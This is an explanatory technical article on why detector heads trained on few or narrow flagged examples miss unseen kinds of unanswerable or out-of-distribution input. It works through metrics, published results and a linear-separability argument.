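# Why detector heads trained on few examples miss unseen unanswerable inputs

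## What is a detector head, and what is it asked to flag?

A detector head is a small trained module that reads a machine-learning model's input or internal features and outputs a score for whether the model should decline to answer. Developers add one because many models have no other way to decline. For example, an animal classifier outputs an animal for every picture, even one of an aeroplane. To train a head, developers collect flagged examples, which are inputs labelled as ones the detector should catch. These examples are often scarce or come from only one or two sources, so a head trained on them may catch similar inputs but miss other kinds of invalid input.

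A small neural network that does arithmetic outputs 12 when given 84 ÷ 7. If it can output only numbers, it must also give a number for 84 ÷ 0, and any number is wrong. More training on valid problems cannot fix this. The network needs either an additional output that means "undefined" or a second module that withholds the answer.

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) notes that an AI system accepts a large set of inputs, only some of which are reasonable problems for its task, and returns the best-scoring member of its output set for every input. For example, the chess program AlphaZero will accept a board on which one side has two kings and output a move, even though the rules of chess define nothing for such a board.

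Davis sees no need to repair AlphaZero, since that board never comes up in a game. Most systems, however, can receive inputs they cannot answer. In VizWiz, a collection of 31,173 photographs with spoken questions from blind and visually impaired people, 28% of the questions are unanswerable. A program that crashes on an invalid input at least shows that something went wrong, whereas a plausible-looking answer gives the user no warning. Davis compares a system that gives such answers to a compiler that turns faulty source code into random executable code. People also act on outputs in ways nobody can foresee, so they need to know which ones are reliable. Working out what information is missing is also the first step towards getting it, as when a robot moves its camera to look round an obstacle.

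Davis's remaining reasons matter more to researchers than to users. Practice on unanswerable questions may improve a system's other skills, and comparisons between people and machines are misleading if they omit such questions, because people handle them well. Unanswerable questions also test how much a system understands, though Davis adds that a system may pass by using "Clever Hans" tricks, named after a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. Such a trick is now called a shortcut, meaning a cue that separates the training examples but is not the reason they should be flagged. If every flagged sum in the calculator's training set ends in the digit 0, and no ordinary one does, "ends in 0" is a shortcut, and a head that relies on it will flag 84 ÷ 10 even though it has an answer.

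### Four designs

Most detectors are built on a backbone, the main network that supplies features to the detector head. The features are a list of numbers that the backbone computes just before its final layer. ViT-B/16, a common image model, computes 768 of them for each picture. The final layer turns the features into one score per possible answer, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A detector can take its input from several points in this process.

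| Design | What it reads | Training labels | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate binary head | The input, or the backbone's features | "Flag" or "ordinary" | One score, usually between 0 and 1 |
| Extra "none of these" class | Whatever the main model reads | The usual answers, plus "none of these" for flagged examples | A probability for every answer and for "none of these" |
| Confidence branch | The features that feed the final layer | The usual answers only | The usual answer and a confidence between 0 and 1 |
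| Threshold on the main model's own score | The main model's output probabilities | None beyond the main model's | "Flag" when the highest probability is too low |

For the calculator, a separate binary head would train on 84 ÷ 7 with the label "ordinary" and 84 ÷ 0 with the label "flag", while the arithmetic network stays unchanged. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) describe an early example in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They froze a trained speech network, added layers on top, and trained only those layers to tell clean recordings from noisy ones. For language models, the usual head of this type is a probe, which is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on the model's internal activations.

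An extra class makes "undefined" one more possible answer alongside the numbers. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) tested similar reading-comprehension systems in *Know What You Don't Know*. Each system outputs a probability that the question has no answer, along with probabilities for the possible answers, and abstains when the no-answer probability exceeds a threshold that the researchers tuned on separate data.

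*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) introduced the confidence branch. It runs alongside the final layer and needs no flagged examples, because it learns from how well the main model does on its ordinary training task. A calculator with such a branch could be trained on valid sums alone. The branch would learn to give hard sums low confidence, but the training would not guarantee low confidence for 84 ÷ 0.

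Thresholding the main model's own score adds no trained module, so it isn't strictly a detector head, but it is the baseline that heads have to beat. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest softmax probability tends to be lower on wrong and unfamiliar inputs, though it can still be far too high. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) still treats this score as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's errors, but notes that it barely responds to small changes along 767 of ViT-B/16's 768 feature directions, because it reduces all the features to a single number.

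A detector's input limits what it can catch. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) point out that a filter that doesn't use the main model cannot learn from that model's mistakes, and in practice is used to catch unfamiliar inputs. A detector that uses the main model's output can also catch errors on familiar inputs, but its performance depends heavily on how well that output reflects those errors. Building the detector and the main model as a single model allows them to be trained together, but requires a new design and sometimes a new training algorithm.

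### Four targets

Researchers use detectors for at least four jobs with overlapping names. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) list five related research problems and say that the subtle differences between them often confuse readers and practitioners.

Some inputs have no answer, or none that the model can output. One example is 84 divided by 0. Davis gives a less obvious example involving a neural network for symbolic integration that Lample and Charton built in 2019. The network outputs elementary functions, those built from arithmetic, trigonometric and exponential functions and their inverses. The integral of sin(sin(x)) exists but is not elementary, so any function the network returns is wrong.

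An input is in-distribution if it comes from the distribution of the main task's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, make the usual distinction between semantic shift, where the input belongs to a new class, and covariate shift, where it belongs to a known class but comes from a new source. A cat-and-dog classifier meets the first when it receives an aeroplane and the second when it receives a cartoon of a cat. An input under covariate shift still has a right answer. The cartoon's label is still "cat", and if a calculator trained on typed sums receives 84 ÷ 7 in handwriting, the answer is still 12. Li and colleagues argue that many applications would do better to handle these inputs than to reject them. An input without an answer can also be in-distribution. If the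 calculator's training sums were a fair sample of what people type, they included some divisions by zero.

A question can also have an answer that the given text doesn't contain. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 such questions for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and the question asks for its name. The paragraph also contains the "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which looks like an answer. Another document may well contain the name, so the flag applies to the question paired with this text. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) separates questions for which the search failed to retrieve a page with the answer from questions that are ill-defined or rest on a false premise. Better search can help only with the first kind. The list is longer for language models. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko,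 Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) include unknown answers, underspecified questions, false premises, subjective questions and outdated information.

A detector head may also be asked to flag inputs that the main model will get wrong, even if the inputs themselves are fine. A model that is weak at arithmetic may fail on 7,846 × 9,283 while a better one may not, so the inputs to flag change whenever the main model changes.

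Detecting a classifier's own mistakes can differ greatly from detecting inputs from new sources. The speech network of Hendrycks and Gimpel mislabelled 29.69% of short slices of speech in the ordinary test set and an average of 30.43% when the recordings carried added background noise. The noisy recordings came from a new source but caused hardly any extra errors. A perfect detector of new sources would have rejected all of them, including the roughly 70% of slices that the network labelled correctly. Shin and Kim report that methods that measure distance in feature space, which were designed to find OOD inputs, are consistently worse than the plain softmax score at predicting a classifier's own mistakes. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) urges the fields that study these problems to test their methods under one protocol. Until they do, a method's good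 result on one target is weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector because invalid inputs are usually rare. If one sum in a hundred is invalid, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Researchers prefer AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen input that should be flagged scores higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

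Suppose a detector scores three inputs it should flag at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and four ordinary inputs at 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.05. Pairing each input it should flag with each ordinary one gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. The scores 0.9 and 0.8 are both higher than all four ordinary scores, so eight pairs are ranked correctly. The score 0.2 is higher than only 0.1 and 0.05, which adds two more. Ten of the 12 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83.

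A deployed system also needs a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 catches two of the three inputs that should be flagged and raises no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.2 catches the third but also flags two of the four ordinary inputs, those scored 0.7 and 0.3. FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the inputs that should be flagged. With only three such inputs, 95% means all of them, so FPR95 is 50%. The detector turns away half of the legitimate inputs at this threshold, even though its AUROC of 0.83 sounds respectable.

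Papers define FPR95 differently depending on which class they treat as "positive". Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, which gives the definition above. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ordinary inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the system accepts 95% of ordinary ones. For the seven scores above, accepting all four ordinary inputs requires a threshold just over 0.7, which also accepts the OOD input at 0.2. That is one of the three OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 33%, compared with 50% for the same detector under the first convention. AUROC is the same under both.

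Papers still define FPR95 differently. Li and colleagues fix the share of accepted ordinary inputs at 95%, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). The medical-imaging benchmark *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) mixes the two conventions, calling OOD inputs positive but setting the threshold by the ordinary ones. Anyone comparing FPR95 across papers has to check each paper's definition first.

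### Few examples and few kinds

These figures don't show which invalid inputs a detector misses. To see that, we have to sort the inputs into kinds, which are groups that share a source or a reason for being invalid, such as pictures of house numbers or division by zero. A kind is seen if the flagged training examples included some of its members, and unseen otherwise. For a calculator head trained on 84 ÷ 0 and 12 ÷ 0, 91 ÷ 0 is a new example of a seen kind, while the square root of −9, in a calculator restricted to real numbers, belongs to an unseen kind.

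Having few examples is therefore different from having few kinds of example. Ten thousand divisions by zero are all one kind, while a dozen flagged inputs can cover many kinds if each is invalid for a different reason. Collecting more divisions by zero adds examples but no new kinds. Outlier exposure is meant to address the lack of kinds by training a model to be uncertain on a large auxiliary set of outliers that excludes the test outliers.

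The number of kinds of unanswerable question in a dataset depends on how they are classified. SQuAD 2.0 has 43,498 unanswerable questions in its training set. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected a sample of 100 questions from the development set and sorted the unanswerable ones into six types, including negations, antonyms and swapped names. Davis lists thirteen categories of unanswerable question about images, and all six types fall under one of them, the false premise.

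The generalisation gap is detection performance on new inputs of seen kinds minus performance on unseen kinds. Suppose that in the worked example the scores 0.9 and 0.8 were for divisions by zero, a kind the head had trained on, and 0.2 was for the square root of −9, a kind it had not. AUROC is then 8/8, or 1, on the seen kind and 2/4, or 0.5, on the unseen kind, so the gap is 0.5. The pooled AUROC of 0.83 does not show that the detector is perfect on one kind and no better than chance on the other.

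Real detectors can show the same pattern. Li and colleagues trained an image network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "none of these" class. The class worked on bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. However, Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech detector, trained on artificial white, brown and pink noise, reached an average AUROC of 0.97, against 0.80 for the softmax score, when tested on Chinese speech and on recordings with sounds such as airports, restaurants and trains. Most of those test sets were still speech with noise added, as in training. The detector scored lowest, 0.90, on the Chinese recordings, which differed in language instead.

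## How much worse do detector heads do on kinds of input they were not trained on?

In published tests, detector heads' AUROC is between about zero and 0.9 lower on kinds of input they were not trained on than on kinds they were. The size of the drop seems to depend on which features the head uses and how similar the unseen kind is to the seen one.

Measuring the gap requires a second set of inputs the detector should flag, none of which were used in training. Many early tests instead used new images from the same two datasets the detector had learned to separate. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, added a third dataset. The detector learns to separate ordinary images in the first dataset from outliers in the second, and is then tested on ordinary images and outliers from the third. Half the test images are outliers,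 so guessing gets 50% right.

A plain binary classifier was almost perfect on the outlier dataset it had trained on. On the third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68% over 308 combinations of datasets, and the average was the same for two network architectures. The methods with the most freedom to fit the training outliers tended to lose the most accuracy. ODIN, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses the outliers only to tune a few settings. It was the best method on large images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

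### One outlier dataset at a time

Kong and Ramanan (2021) followed the same protocol in *OpenGAN* and published the result for every pairing. Their ordinary images came from TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The outliers came from CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits) or Cityscapes (street scenes), all resized to match TinyImageNet. They trained a binary classifier to separate TinyImageNet from one of these four datasets, then tested it with each of the four as the outliers.

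They built two versions of the classifier. One is a convolutional network that takes pixels as input, and the other is a small head that takes features from a ResNet-18, an image network they had already trained on the 200 classes. Each cell below gives the AUROC on pixels, then on features.

| Trained on | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on SVHN | Tested on MNIST | Tested on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
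| CIFAR-10 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.999 / 0.933 | 0.101 / 0.916 | 0.895 / 0.699 |
| SVHN | 0.935 / 0.940 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.453 / 0.979 | 0.972 / 0.863 |
| MNIST | 0.411 / 0.893 | 0.340 / 0.961 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.113 / 0.781 |
| Cityscapes | 0.317 / 0.881 | 0.512 / 0.926 | 0.100 / 0.949 | 0.999 / 0.968 |

On pixels, the classifier scores 0.999 whenever it is tested on the dataset it trained on. It averages 0.51 over the twelve pairings with an unseen test dataset, a gap of 0.49. That average is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing mostly because high and low scores offset each other. Four of the twelve scores are about 0.9 or higher, seven are below 0.5, and only one reflects guessing. For example, the classifier trained on CIFAR-10 detects house numbers as well as it detects CIFAR-10, but scores 0.101 on handwritten digits.

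An AUROC that far below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. When the classifier is trained on Cityscapes and tested on MNIST, its AUROC is 0.100, so in nine out of ten pairs it gives the digit a lower outlier score than the TinyImageNet photograph. If we set the threshold to accept 90% of the photographs, the detector catches at most 11% of the digits. This is because every digit it catches outscores all the accepted photographs, so the share of digits caught, multiplied by 0.9, cannot exceed 0.100. Reversing the scores would raise the AUROC on digits to 0.900 but lower it to 0.001 on street scenes, and nobody would know to reverse them without some digits to test on.

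The head that reads features does much better. It averages 0.99 on seen datasets and 0.89 on unseen ones, a gap of 0.10, and none of its rankings is reversed. Its worst result is 0.699, from training on CIFAR-10 and testing on Cityscapes. Every dataset is seen in some tests and unseen in others, so the gap isn't due to some datasets being hard to detect. The head scores 0.968 on street scenes when it has trained on them and averages 0.78 when it has not.

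Even though it was trained on other kinds of outliers, the head's 0.89 on these four datasets beats the usual baseline, the highest softmax probability, which averages 0.75 without any training on outliers. But a detector that only measures how far an image's features lie from those of the nearest TinyImageNet training image averages 0.88, also without training on outliers. So on unseen kinds, training on outliers gained the head almost nothing over this simple distance. Kong and Ramanan also tried adding an "other" class to the main classifier. Averaged over seen and unseen datasets together, it scored 0.936, slightly better than the separate head's 0.918.

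Each of these heads had plenty of training examples, but only of one kind of input. Each used the training images of a whole dataset, and MNIST, for example, has 70,000 images in total. More digits would not have helped the pixel classifier with street scenes, because it already separated digits from photographs almost perfectly. The experiment doesn't show how quickly the gap would shrink if a head trained on two or three kinds.

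Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a detector that has no trained head and measures how far an input lies from the training data in a vision transformer's feature space. They used one outlier dataset to choose 32 directions of that space and dropped the rest. Detection improved on that dataset but became significantly worse on two others, one of textures and one of plants and animals. Tuning a detector to one kind of outlier can reduce its accuracy on others even when nobody trains a classifier on the outliers.

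### A hundred out-of-scope queries

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested nearly the opposite case, with few but very varied flagged examples. Their dataset imitates requests to a digital assistant. It has 22,500 queries that belong to 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, and 1,200 out-of-scope queries that belong to none of them, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The training set has 15,000 in-scope queries and only 100 out-of-scope ones. Another 100 out-of-scope queries are for validation and 1,000 are for testing.

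Crowdworkers wrote many of the out-of-scope queries in response to prompts on different topics. Each of these prompts supplied at most four queries, and the researchers kept all queries from one prompt in the same part of the dataset. If we count each prompt as a kind, the test consists largely of unseen kinds.

The researchers compared three designs: an extra class, a threshold and a separate binary classifier. They measured accuracy on in-scope queries and recall on out-of-scope queries (the share that the system flags). These are the results for BERT, a language model they trained further on this task, which had the best in-scope accuracy.

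| Design | Flagged training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Threshold | None (validation queries set the threshold) | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Binary, with 1,000 in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Binary, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 plus 14,750 sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

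With 100 flagged examples, the extra-class system classifies nearly every in-scope query correctly but assigns one of the 150 intents to 597 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries. The plain threshold catches more of them without training on any, as it does for six of the seven classifiers in the study. But the threshold was unreliable. For Rasa, an open-source toolkit, halving the in-scope training data cut the threshold's out-of-scope recall from 31.2% to 1.0%.

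Raising the number of flagged examples from 100 to 250 increased the extra class's recall for all seven classifiers, with Rasa reaching the highest at 66.0%. The added queries presumably also covered new topics, so we can't tell whether the number or the variety of examples helped. The Wikipedia sentences multiplied the flagged examples by 60 but look nothing like requests to an assistant. With them, BERT's recall fell from 46.5% to 40.4%, and that of another strong classifier fell from 52.8% to 32.4%, although three weaker classifiers improved. This comparison is imperfect because the runs without Wikipedia also used fewer in-scope queries.

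Unfamiliar topics explain only part of the low recall. A system that sees 150 ordinary queries for every flagged one learns to flag rarely. When Larson and colleagues halved the in-scope training queries and kept all 100 out-of-scope ones, recall on out-of-scope queries rose for all seven classifiers, though only slightly for BERT. BERT's accuracy on in-scope queries was 96.9%, so it wrongly flagged at most 3.1% of them, and a system readier to flag would have caught more out-of-scope queries. The study doesn't report recall on new queries from the training prompts, so nobody can calculate a generalisation gap from it.

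Experts had to check the flagged queries as they were collected, because only about 69% of those that crowdworkers wrote to be out-of-scope really were. Developers often can't check their ordinary data so carefully. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *IMPACT*, a paper on detecting anomalies in time series, that training data labelled as normal may contain anomalies, including some of unseen kinds. A head trained on such data learns to accept inputs it should flag, so tests with clean ordinary data may understate the gap in practice.

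### Does the gap persist with current backbones?

ResNet-18 and BERT are now old and small. The best recent reason for optimism about unfamiliar inputs comes from detectors of AI-generated images. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained linear heads on several backbones whose weights were frozen. The training set's AI-generated images were 162,000 outputs of one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the test covered that generator and nine others.

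On the largest version of DINOv3, a family of backbones that learn from images without human labels, the head scored an AUROC of 1.00 on the seen generator and averaged 0.99 on the nine unseen ones. On ViT-L, a smaller version than this one of about seven billion parameters, the figures were 0.98 and 0.94. Adobe's Firefly was the hardest generator for both versions, with scores of 0.92 on the largest and 0.77 on ViT-L. The largest version's gap between seen and unseen generators was therefore close to zero on average, but about 0.08 on Firefly.

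With the even smaller ViT-B backbone, the head did better on unseen generators (0.90) than on the seen one, Stable Diffusion (0.86). The other generators' images were probably easier for that backbone to recognise, since training on Stable Diffusion is very unlikely to have made the head worse at detecting it. When a head is trained on only one kind of input, the gap between seen and unseen kinds reflects differences in difficulty as well as novelty. A full grid of training and test pairings, like the one in *OpenGAN*, is therefore more informative.

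This success may not carry over to unanswerable inputs. A generated picture of a cat is still answerable, since a classifier can correctly label it as a cat. The ten generators also all produce images by gradually removing noise, and Cozzolino and colleagues found that their detectors rely on subtle statistical traces of this process, not on visible mistakes in the picture. A division by zero and the square root of a negative number need not share any such trace. The similarity between generators isn't superficial, however. PixelDiT and Scale-RAE, which appeared in November 2025 and January 2026, have designs quite different from Stable Diffusion 1.4, yet the head on the largest backbone detected both almost perfectly.

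A generator that is new to the head may not be new to the backbone. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) notes that backbones such as DINOv3 can pick up useful cues from generated images in their original training data. It also shows that good features don't guarantee good transfer. With the same Stable Diffusion training images, a linear head on DINOv3 averaged 94.3% over nine collections of images from the wild, while one on PE, a backbone that links images to text, averaged 84.8%. Yet PE's features separate real from generated images more cleanly, with the two groups' scores overlapping by 1.1%, compared with 9.0% for DINOv3. The head trained on one generator didn't make full use of the information in PE's features.

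In face recognition, detector heads on large backbones still make more errors on datasets they were not trained on. Attackers try to fool face recognition systems by holding up a printed photograph or a screen. Lorenz, George and Marcel (2026), in *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, trained linear heads on 24 frozen backbones to detect these attacks, using one of four datasets for each head. The error rate is the average of the share of attacks accepted and the share of genuine faces rejected, so guessing gives 50%. InternViT-6B, a backbone with 5.5 billion parameters, had the lowest average error when training and test images came from the same dataset. After training on the dataset MSU-MFSD, its error was 4.4% on that dataset and between 14.7% and 45.3% on the other three. DeepPixBiS, a smaller network designed for this task, had an error of 7.9% on MSU-MFSD after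 the same training and between 36.5% and 49.7% on the others.

Not all of that increase comes from unseen attacks, because all four datasets contain printed photographs and replayed videos. The cameras and lighting differ between datasets for genuine faces as well as for attacks, so some of the extra errors may be genuine faces that the head rejected. In Kong and Ramanan's experiment, the ordinary images always came from TinyImageNet, so a change in them could not have caused the gap.

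Tests on industrial defects hold out whole classes of anomaly, but some don't report scores for the classes seen in training. *Open-Set Supervised 3D Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains detectors on a few known defects in scanned objects and tests them on the remaining classes. For model aeroplanes with two training samples per class, four versions of earlier detectors scored AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.51, and the paper's own method scored 0.58. Training on four samples per class didn't help. These scores are poor, but without scores for seen defects we can't tell whether the detectors failed to generalise or failed to learn the task at all.

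Yao, Hou and colleagues (2026) made the fuller comparison, on tabular data, in *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection*. They trained detectors on some classes of anomaly, then gradually raised the share of test anomalies from other classes. In one setting, the known anomalies were far from normal data and the unseen ones were close to it. Detectors designed to learn from a few labelled anomalies ranked first when every test anomaly was of a known class. Their performance dropped sharply as the share of unseen classes rose, and they fell behind both general-purpose decision trees and models pretrained on many tables. The pretrained models also got worse, but by less.

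Unseen anomalies that lie close to normal data are harder for any method to detect, so the drop in that setting overstates the effect of novelty alone. This added difficulty doesn't explain why the specialised detectors lost their lead, since every method faced the same test. When the known anomalies were also close to normal data, the specialised detectors trailed the pretrained models even on those known anomalies.

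On the metal nut dataset, DevNet, a specialised detector, gave high scores to defects of the known classes and scores near zero to unseen defects, even ones that lay close to the known defects in feature space. LimiX, a pretrained model that used the same labelled examples, detected both known and unseen defects.

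## Why does a head fit its few examples without learning the rule?

Many different rules fit a few training examples, so a head can label all of them correctly with a rule that fails on most other inputs. Suppose the calculator's head trains on three flagged inputs, 84 ÷ 0, 23 ÷ 0 and 7 ÷ 0, and three ordinary ones, 84 ÷ 4, 23 ÷ 1 and 7 ÷ 7. At least four rules for flagging an input get all six right:

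- It is 84 ÷ 0, 23 ÷ 0 or 7 ÷ 0.
- One of its operands is 0.
- Its second operand is 0.
- No real number satisfies the definition of its answer.

The last rule is the one we want. For example, 84 ÷ 0 has no answer because no number multiplied by 0 gives 84. The table applies each rule to six new inputs, the first four of which have no answer. A remainder has to be at least 0 and smaller than the divisor, so 23 mod 0 has no answer. The logarithm of 5 to base 0 has no answer because no power of 0 equals 5. We count the logarithm's base as its first operand.

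| New input | Right label | One of the three inputs | An operand is 0 | Second operand is 0 | No real number fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 ÷ 0 | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| 23 mod 0 | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| √−9 | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| log base 0 of 5 | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass | Flag |
| 0 ÷ 5 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Pass | Pass |
| 6 + 0 | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Pass |
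| **Caught, out of 4** | | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| **False alarms, out of 2** | | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The four rules agree on all six training inputs and disagree on all six new ones. All 2⁶ = 64 ways to label the new inputs are compatible with the training labels.

Adding 0 ÷ 5 and 6 + 0 to the training set as ordinary examples eliminates two of the rules, because "an operand is 0" wrongly flags both and "the second operand is 0" wrongly flags 6 + 0. The list of three inputs still fits, and so does a narrower rule, "a division whose second operand is 0", which catches only 51 ÷ 0. Ordinary examples can remove false alarms, but they can't teach the head to flag √−9.

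Adding √−9 to the training set as a flagged example would rule out the narrower rule too. A head could still fit the larger set with "division by 0 or the root of a negative number", which misses 23 mod 0 and the logarithm. Even the fourth rule is incomplete, because it doesn't flag 0 ÷ 0. Any number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so every real number satisfies the definition of 0 ÷ 0. The full rule is that exactly one real number must satisfy the definition, but nothing in the training set distinguishes it from the fourth rule.

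### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and flags the input if the total is above zero. With two features, the boundary between flagged and ordinary points is a straight line. With more features, it is a flat surface of higher dimension. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many labellings of a set of points such a boundary can reproduce.

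Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of labellings of p points that a head with N adjustable numbers can reproduce. For a head on d features, N is d + 1, because the bias counts too. Take any labelling that the head can reproduce and add a new point. If some boundary for that labelling passes exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one adjustable number, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings count twice. This gives

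C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1).

A single point has two possible labels, so C(1, N) = 2. Working up from there gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p − 1 choose 0) + (p − 1 choose 1) + … + (p − 1 choose N − 1)].

With two features, N is 3. Three points have 2³ = 8 labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a line can reproduce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, but the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a line cannot reproduce two of them. If the four points are the corners of a square, those two are the labellings that give one label to one pair of diagonally opposite corners and the other label to the other pair.

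When p is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ᵖ, the number of all possible labellings. This requires the points to be in general position, which for two features means that no three lie on one line. Suppose a probe reads 4,096 features of a language model and trains on 25 flagged and 25 ordinary inputs. There are more than a million billion ways to label those 50 inputs, and for each one there is a linear head that fits it perfectly. A head could therefore reach 100% training accuracy even if we chose the labels by tossing a coin.

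The same argument applies to inputs outside the training set. Adding a 51st input keeps the total far below 4,097, so one linear head can fit all 50 examples and flag the new input, while another fits all 50 and passes it. In fact, a linear head can fit the 50 examples together with any labelling of up to 4,047 new inputs.

The head may still have learned the right rule, but its perfect fit is no evidence that it did. Real features can also violate the assumption of general position. For example, two inputs may have identical features, in which case no head can separate them.

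A perfect fit becomes informative when there are many more examples than features. A linear head on 4,096 features has 4,097 adjustable numbers. With twice that many examples, it can reproduce exactly half of all possible labellings, and the share soon falls close to zero as more examples are added. A linear head on 512 features that separates 100,000 images has almost certainly found a real difference between the two groups. That difference can still be the wrong one, as the large gaps for heads trained on whole image datasets showed. A head can fit a few examples by memorising them, and it can fit many examples of one kind by learning a cue that only that kind has.

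### How much heads memorise in practice

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much a head can memorise from a network's features. They gave each training image a fixed random label unrelated to its content. While the network learned the real classes, a second head learned to predict the random labels from the network's features. The random labels were used to train only this head, not the backbone, so the head had to rely on details of individual images that were already in the features.

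The head was a single linear layer. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, whereas guessing among the 100,000 possible labels would give 0.001%. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs, a large enough head reached 100%. An earlier paper, *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric* (2024), also found that a single layer was enough to predict random labels, and that accuracy on them kept rising after the network had fitted nearly all the real labels.

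These heads are much larger than a detector head. The ImageNet backbone, ViT-B/32, computes 768 features, so a linear layer with 100,000 outputs has about 77 million weights. A binary head on the same features has 768 weights and a bias. When Becker and colleagues used a smaller head with 1,024 possible labels, it could memorise only small subsets of CIFAR-100. A binary head is therefore far too small to memorise a million images, but it can easily memorise a few hundred flagged examples.

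How much a head memorises also depends on the backbone. On a backbone with random, untrained weights, the same kind of head failed to fit the labels. In a trained backbone, a head attached after the first of its 12 blocks predicted almost none of the labels, even though most of the image's detail was still there. Accuracy was high only in later blocks. A suitable boundary exists by the counting argument, but training may not find it when the features are poor.

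Preventing memorisation may not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues tried it with ordinary classes by adding a penalty that pushed the backbone to remove whatever the random-label head was using. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5% on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100. On a version of ImageNet where some classes have few images, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. They suggest that the features shared by a few images may be accidents of the sample, and that a network that can't memorise individual images has to rely on those accidents.

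If this also applies to detector heads, preventing memorisation could make a head worse when flagged examples are scarce. In the calculator table, a head that memorises the three flagged inputs catches no other unanswerable inputs, but it raises no false alarms. If it instead learns the pattern all three share, "an operand is 0", it flags every sum with a zero in it.

### Directions that training never changes

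A linear head can also fail because its examples contain no information about the feature that matters. The head turns its weighted sum w·x + b into a score s between 0 and 1 using the logistic function, s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)). Here x is the list of features, w the list of weights and b the bias. Let y be 1 for a flagged example and 0 for an ordinary one. With the usual loss, one step of gradient descent on one example changes the weights by

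η (y − s) x,

where η is a small step size. Every change is a multiple of the example's own features. After any number of steps, the weights equal their starting values plus some combination of the training examples' features. In mathematical terms, the total change lies in the span of those features. Fifty examples span at most 50 of 4,096 dimensions, so in at least 4,046 directions the weights keep their starting values. If training also includes weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, they drift towards zero in those directions.

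Suppose the calculator's backbone has two features. Division by zero activates the first, the square root of a negative number activates the second, and ordinary sums activate neither. The flagged examples are all divisions by zero, and both weights start at zero. Training can then give w = (6, 0) and b = −3. A division by zero has features (1, 0) and a weighted sum of 6 − 3 = 3, so it scores 0.95. The square root of −9 has features (0, 1) and a weighted sum of −3, so it scores 0.05, the same as an ordinary sum. The second feature perfectly separates negative roots from ordinary sums, but the head gives it zero weight.

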